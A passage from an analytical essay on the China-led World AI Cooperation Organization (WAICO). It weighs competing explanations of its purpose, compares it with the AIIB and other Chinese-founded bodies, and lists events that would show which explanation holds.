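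WAICO's plan to match supply with demand is the strongest support for this explanation, because China has far more AI products to supply than any other member. But China does not need WAICO to spread its models. Alibaba's Qwen models were ahead of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama in downloads before WAICO had an office. Qwen passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Gemma and 227 million for Llama in 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in *China's AI alliance keeps growing*. Chatham House gives a total of only about one billion for Qwen, so the counts are unreliable, but Qwen is ahead on either figure.

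WAICO could affect what governments buy more than what programmers download. A ministry choosing a data center or a system for tax records wants a supplier it can trust for ten years, and an introduction from an international organization might help it find one. But China has other ways to reach these buyers. Kazakhstan's deals in July were between Kazakh and Chinese organizations, and WAICO is not known to have had any part in them.

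Changes in Chinese policy could provide a better test of whether WAICO's main purpose is to spread Chinese models. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download their model weights. Chatham House thinks restrictions would make Chinese models less attractive abroad. If China restricted downloads for everyone, this explanation of WAICO would be harder to believe. If it exempted WAICO members, the case for this explanation would become very strong, and other governments would have a new reason to join.

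### A group that backs China at the UN

Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO may help China more by bringing it partners and steady support at the UN than by setting norms. Before the signing, Basu similarly expected China to use the organization to reach a first agreement on AI questions and then coordinate what members said at the UN.

The idea depends on developing countries' majority in the General Assembly and on the possibility that governments that meet regularly will find it easier to agree.

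WAICO's 38 signatories still have fewer than a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that China plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South. WAICO would need 97 members for a majority in the Assembly.

China and Zambia already chair a larger group, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which Basu says comprises eighty countries and UN entities. China's 2024 resolution on capacity building also won unanimous support two years before WAICO's agreement.

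WAICO could still add something, because its permanent staff could draft a common position months before a vote. A country like Dominica, with few diplomats to follow every negotiation in New York, might welcome a ready-made text. WAICO also includes Russia and Kazakhstan, which do not belong to the G77, and leaves out India, which often resists Chinese leadership.

This is a prediction about future votes. It would be weakened if WAICO's members still divided on contested AI resolutions as they did before joining, or if they never discussed UN business in the Council.

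### A new label for existing aid

Blablová also thinks WAICO mostly groups together China's existing bilateral projects. That fits her point about the UN, since a government can put old projects under a new name to gather supporters.

Xi's July pledge of new regional centers, one of them with BRICS, also continued earlier work. In his essay, Basu expected WAICO to expand China's existing network of cooperation centers, which included one with BRICS, opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and another with Laos.

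China has also kept starting AI projects outside WAICO. In September 2026, two months after the signing, Xi proposed an open-source AI community at the BRICS summit, according to *China’s AI push to the Global South*, from the Chinese business school publication CKGSB Knowledge. The community would cover language models, applications and technical training, which are close to WAICO's own work. If China saw WAICO as the main home for such projects, Xi could have proposed the community there. He may have chosen BRICS because WAICO was not ready, or because BRICS includes India and the United Arab Emirates.

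China did not need a treaty just to create a label. Since 2021 it has launched global initiatives on development, security and civilization without asking other states to ratify anything. A treaty organization is slower and more expensive, and it gives other governments a formal say. China's decision to create one suggests that it wants WAICO to last, and perhaps to do more than China's existing programmes.

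The view that WAICO is a new label for old Chinese aid therefore explains its first months better than its legal form. New money from other members would count against this view, as would a project that China had no part in before, such as Brazil using WAICO to train civil servants from Mozambique in Portuguese.

### How the American and Chinese strategies differ

All five explanations fit into a wider competition in which China and the United States have different strengths. Vaknin describes the American strategy as control over chips, the machines that make them, computing infrastructure and the leading models. Partners get access if the United States trusts them. China has less to withhold, so it relies on low prices, open models, training and international institutions.

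This difference helps explain why China founded an organization and the United States did not. American companies already sell the products that most governments want, and the US government can negotiate access one country at a time. China has to persuade governments to try an alternative, and an organization gives it regular opportunities to do so.

American policy has also left more room for China. Basu notes that diplomacy in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At the start of 2026, the administration withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Poorer countries that wanted such help then had less reason to turn to the United States.

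China controls content and the movement of data at home, so it would be wrong to call China open and the United States closed. Chandola, quoted by India's World, describes Chinese openness as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities", as distinct from open markets or a free flow of information. A Kenyan company that can freely download a Chinese model still could not freely offer a chatbot to people in China.

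The contrast may also be shrinking. Chatham House points out that Nvidia has released an open model, Nemotron 3.5, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants the United States to lower barriers to open-source AI. If American companies offered more good open models while China restricted its own, WAICO would lose much of its appeal.

In its July comment, Chatham House argued that the two governments both concentrate on who may have AI models and pay too little attention to what the models do. This criticism seems a little unfair to Xi, who called for safeguards against loss of control, but it describes WAICO's announced priorities well.

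### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has founded several other institutions, and their records show how it might behave in WAICO. Vaknin cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) as an example of the pattern WAICO follows. China proposed and hosts both organizations, and opened them to countries with a wide range of political systems. The United States objected to the bank as well, partly because it feared weaker lending standards.

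The bank has been more conventional than its early critics expected. It financed many of its first projects jointly with the World Bank and other established lenders, and adopted environmental and social rules broadly like theirs. Its founding treaty lets companies from any country compete for the contracts the bank finances. India, despite its poor relations with China, has been the largest borrower. This record supports the idea that a Chinese-led organization can serve other countries' needs.

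The bank has also acted against the interests of a close Chinese partner. In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, it put its activities in Russia and Belarus on hold, even though Russia was one of its largest shareholders.

China nevertheless holds about 26% of the bank's votes, enough to block major decisions that require a three-quarters majority, and both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese. In 2023 Canada froze its ties with the bank after Bob Pickard, the Canadian who ran its communications, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank rejected the accusation.

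This record is only partly reassuring because WAICO lacks two pressures that the bank faces. The bank's Western members could press for strict rules, and the international investors it borrows from would charge it more if they thought politics decided its loans. WAICO has no comparable group of members and no such investors, so Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would have to do most of the pressing for strict rules.

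### The International Organization for Mediation

The International Organization for Mediation is a closer match. It helps states and companies settle disputes if both sides agree to use it. China and 32 other countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, including Belarus, Cuba, Indonesia and Pakistan, which all later signed the WAICO agreement. As with WAICO, no major Western country signed at the start.

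China can get a new body running quickly, as it did with the mediation organization. That organization's convention needed only three ratifications and took effect that August, three months after the signing. The organization opened in October, with Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, as its first secretary-general. Nearly five months after its own signing, WAICO had two known consents and no announced head. If its agreement has the same threshold as the mediation convention, it needs only one more state's consent.

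Cheng's appointment and the bank's two Chinese presidents suggest that WAICO's first head may well come from China too. A Chinese head would not prove that China controlled the organization, but a secretary-general from Kazakhstan or Brazil would clearly break with the pattern.

The mediation organization is a poor guide to WAICO's purpose, though, because it offers a very different service. A mediator is useful only if both sides consider it fair, so the mediation organization would soon lose users if it favored China. WAICO could favor Chinese suppliers for years and still give members something they wanted.

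### The World Data Organization

SESEC links WAICO with the World Data Organization in Beijing, describing a division of labor in which Beijing is the center for data governance and Shanghai the center for AI. Developers need data to train models, so the two subjects overlap heavily, and WAICO may leave some of the overlapping work to the World Data Organization.

WAICO and the World Data Organization appear to differ in legal form. The World Data Organization seems to be an association whose members include companies and research institutions, and it is not known to rest on a treaty between governments. Such a body can write technical guidelines and bring companies together, which is most of what China would need to spread its technology or influence standards, but it cannot bring governments together to agree on how to vote at the UN.

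China chose the more demanding form, a treaty body, for WAICO. This modestly supports Blablová and Basu's suggestion that support from governments matters to China in WAICO. But China may have had other reasons, since a treaty body also has more prestige, and poorer governments may find it easier to accept help from an organization in which they have a seat.

### Which explanations are compatible

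One project could fit all five explanations. Suppose WAICO helped Ethiopia's agriculture ministry adopt a Chinese model that recognizes crop diseases from photographs. Farmers would lose less of their harvest, and a Chinese company would gain a large user. The ministry might then ask other suppliers to match the Chinese data format. Ethiopia's diplomats would have another reason to support China at the UN, and China might have planned the project before WAICO existed.

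Basu makes a similar point about China's AI diplomacy in general, calling the spread of technology and the effort to influence UN debates "two sides of the same coin". The first increases China's power, and the second makes its approach to governance more acceptable.

The explanations imply different behavior when China's interests conflict with those of other members. A WAICO meant to help its members would recommend a Brazilian model that recognized the diseases better than a Chinese one, but a WAICO meant to spread Chinese technology would not. Similarly, a real forum for developing countries would have to let members oppose China at the UN, while a group founded to support China there would have little reason to.

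The idea that WAICO is only a new label for old projects conflicts most clearly with the idea of a powerful rule-maker, because a body that only renames projects cannot set standards. But WAICO could begin as a label and take on real work, such as setting standards, once it had staff and money.

### Events that would separate them

India's World suggests watching whether WAICO gets sustained funding, whether its work influences members' AI strategies, and whether countries treat it as genuinely multilateral. These are sensible measures of importance, but the first two would not show what WAICO is for, since a well-funded WAICO could fit almost any of the explanations. More specific events would be better evidence of its purpose.

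| Event | Explanation it would support | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The poorest members get the most help, and can choose products from any country | Remedy | China is building goodwill first |
| Members adopt a WAICO standard that differs from the UN telecommunications agency's | Rival rule-maker | The WAICO standard is simply better |
| China restricts its open models but exempts WAICO members | Channel for technology | China trusts these governments more |
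| Members that used to disagree with China on AI begin to vote with it at the UN | Support at the UN | Their governments have changed |
| The first budget contains only Chinese money and older Chinese projects | New label | New projects take longer to prepare |

The first budget will probably be the earliest of these to appear, because WAICO can do little without one. It would be especially useful if it listed the projects and the companies that carried them out.

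Votes at the UN will take longer to interpret. A joint WAICO statement at the Global Dialogue in New York in 2027 would show that the members had begun to coordinate, but analysts would need the drafts to learn who influenced whom. It would strongly support Blablová's explanation if China proposed the text and nobody changed it. If Brazil or Kenya rewrote it, the members would have started to use WAICO for their own purposes.
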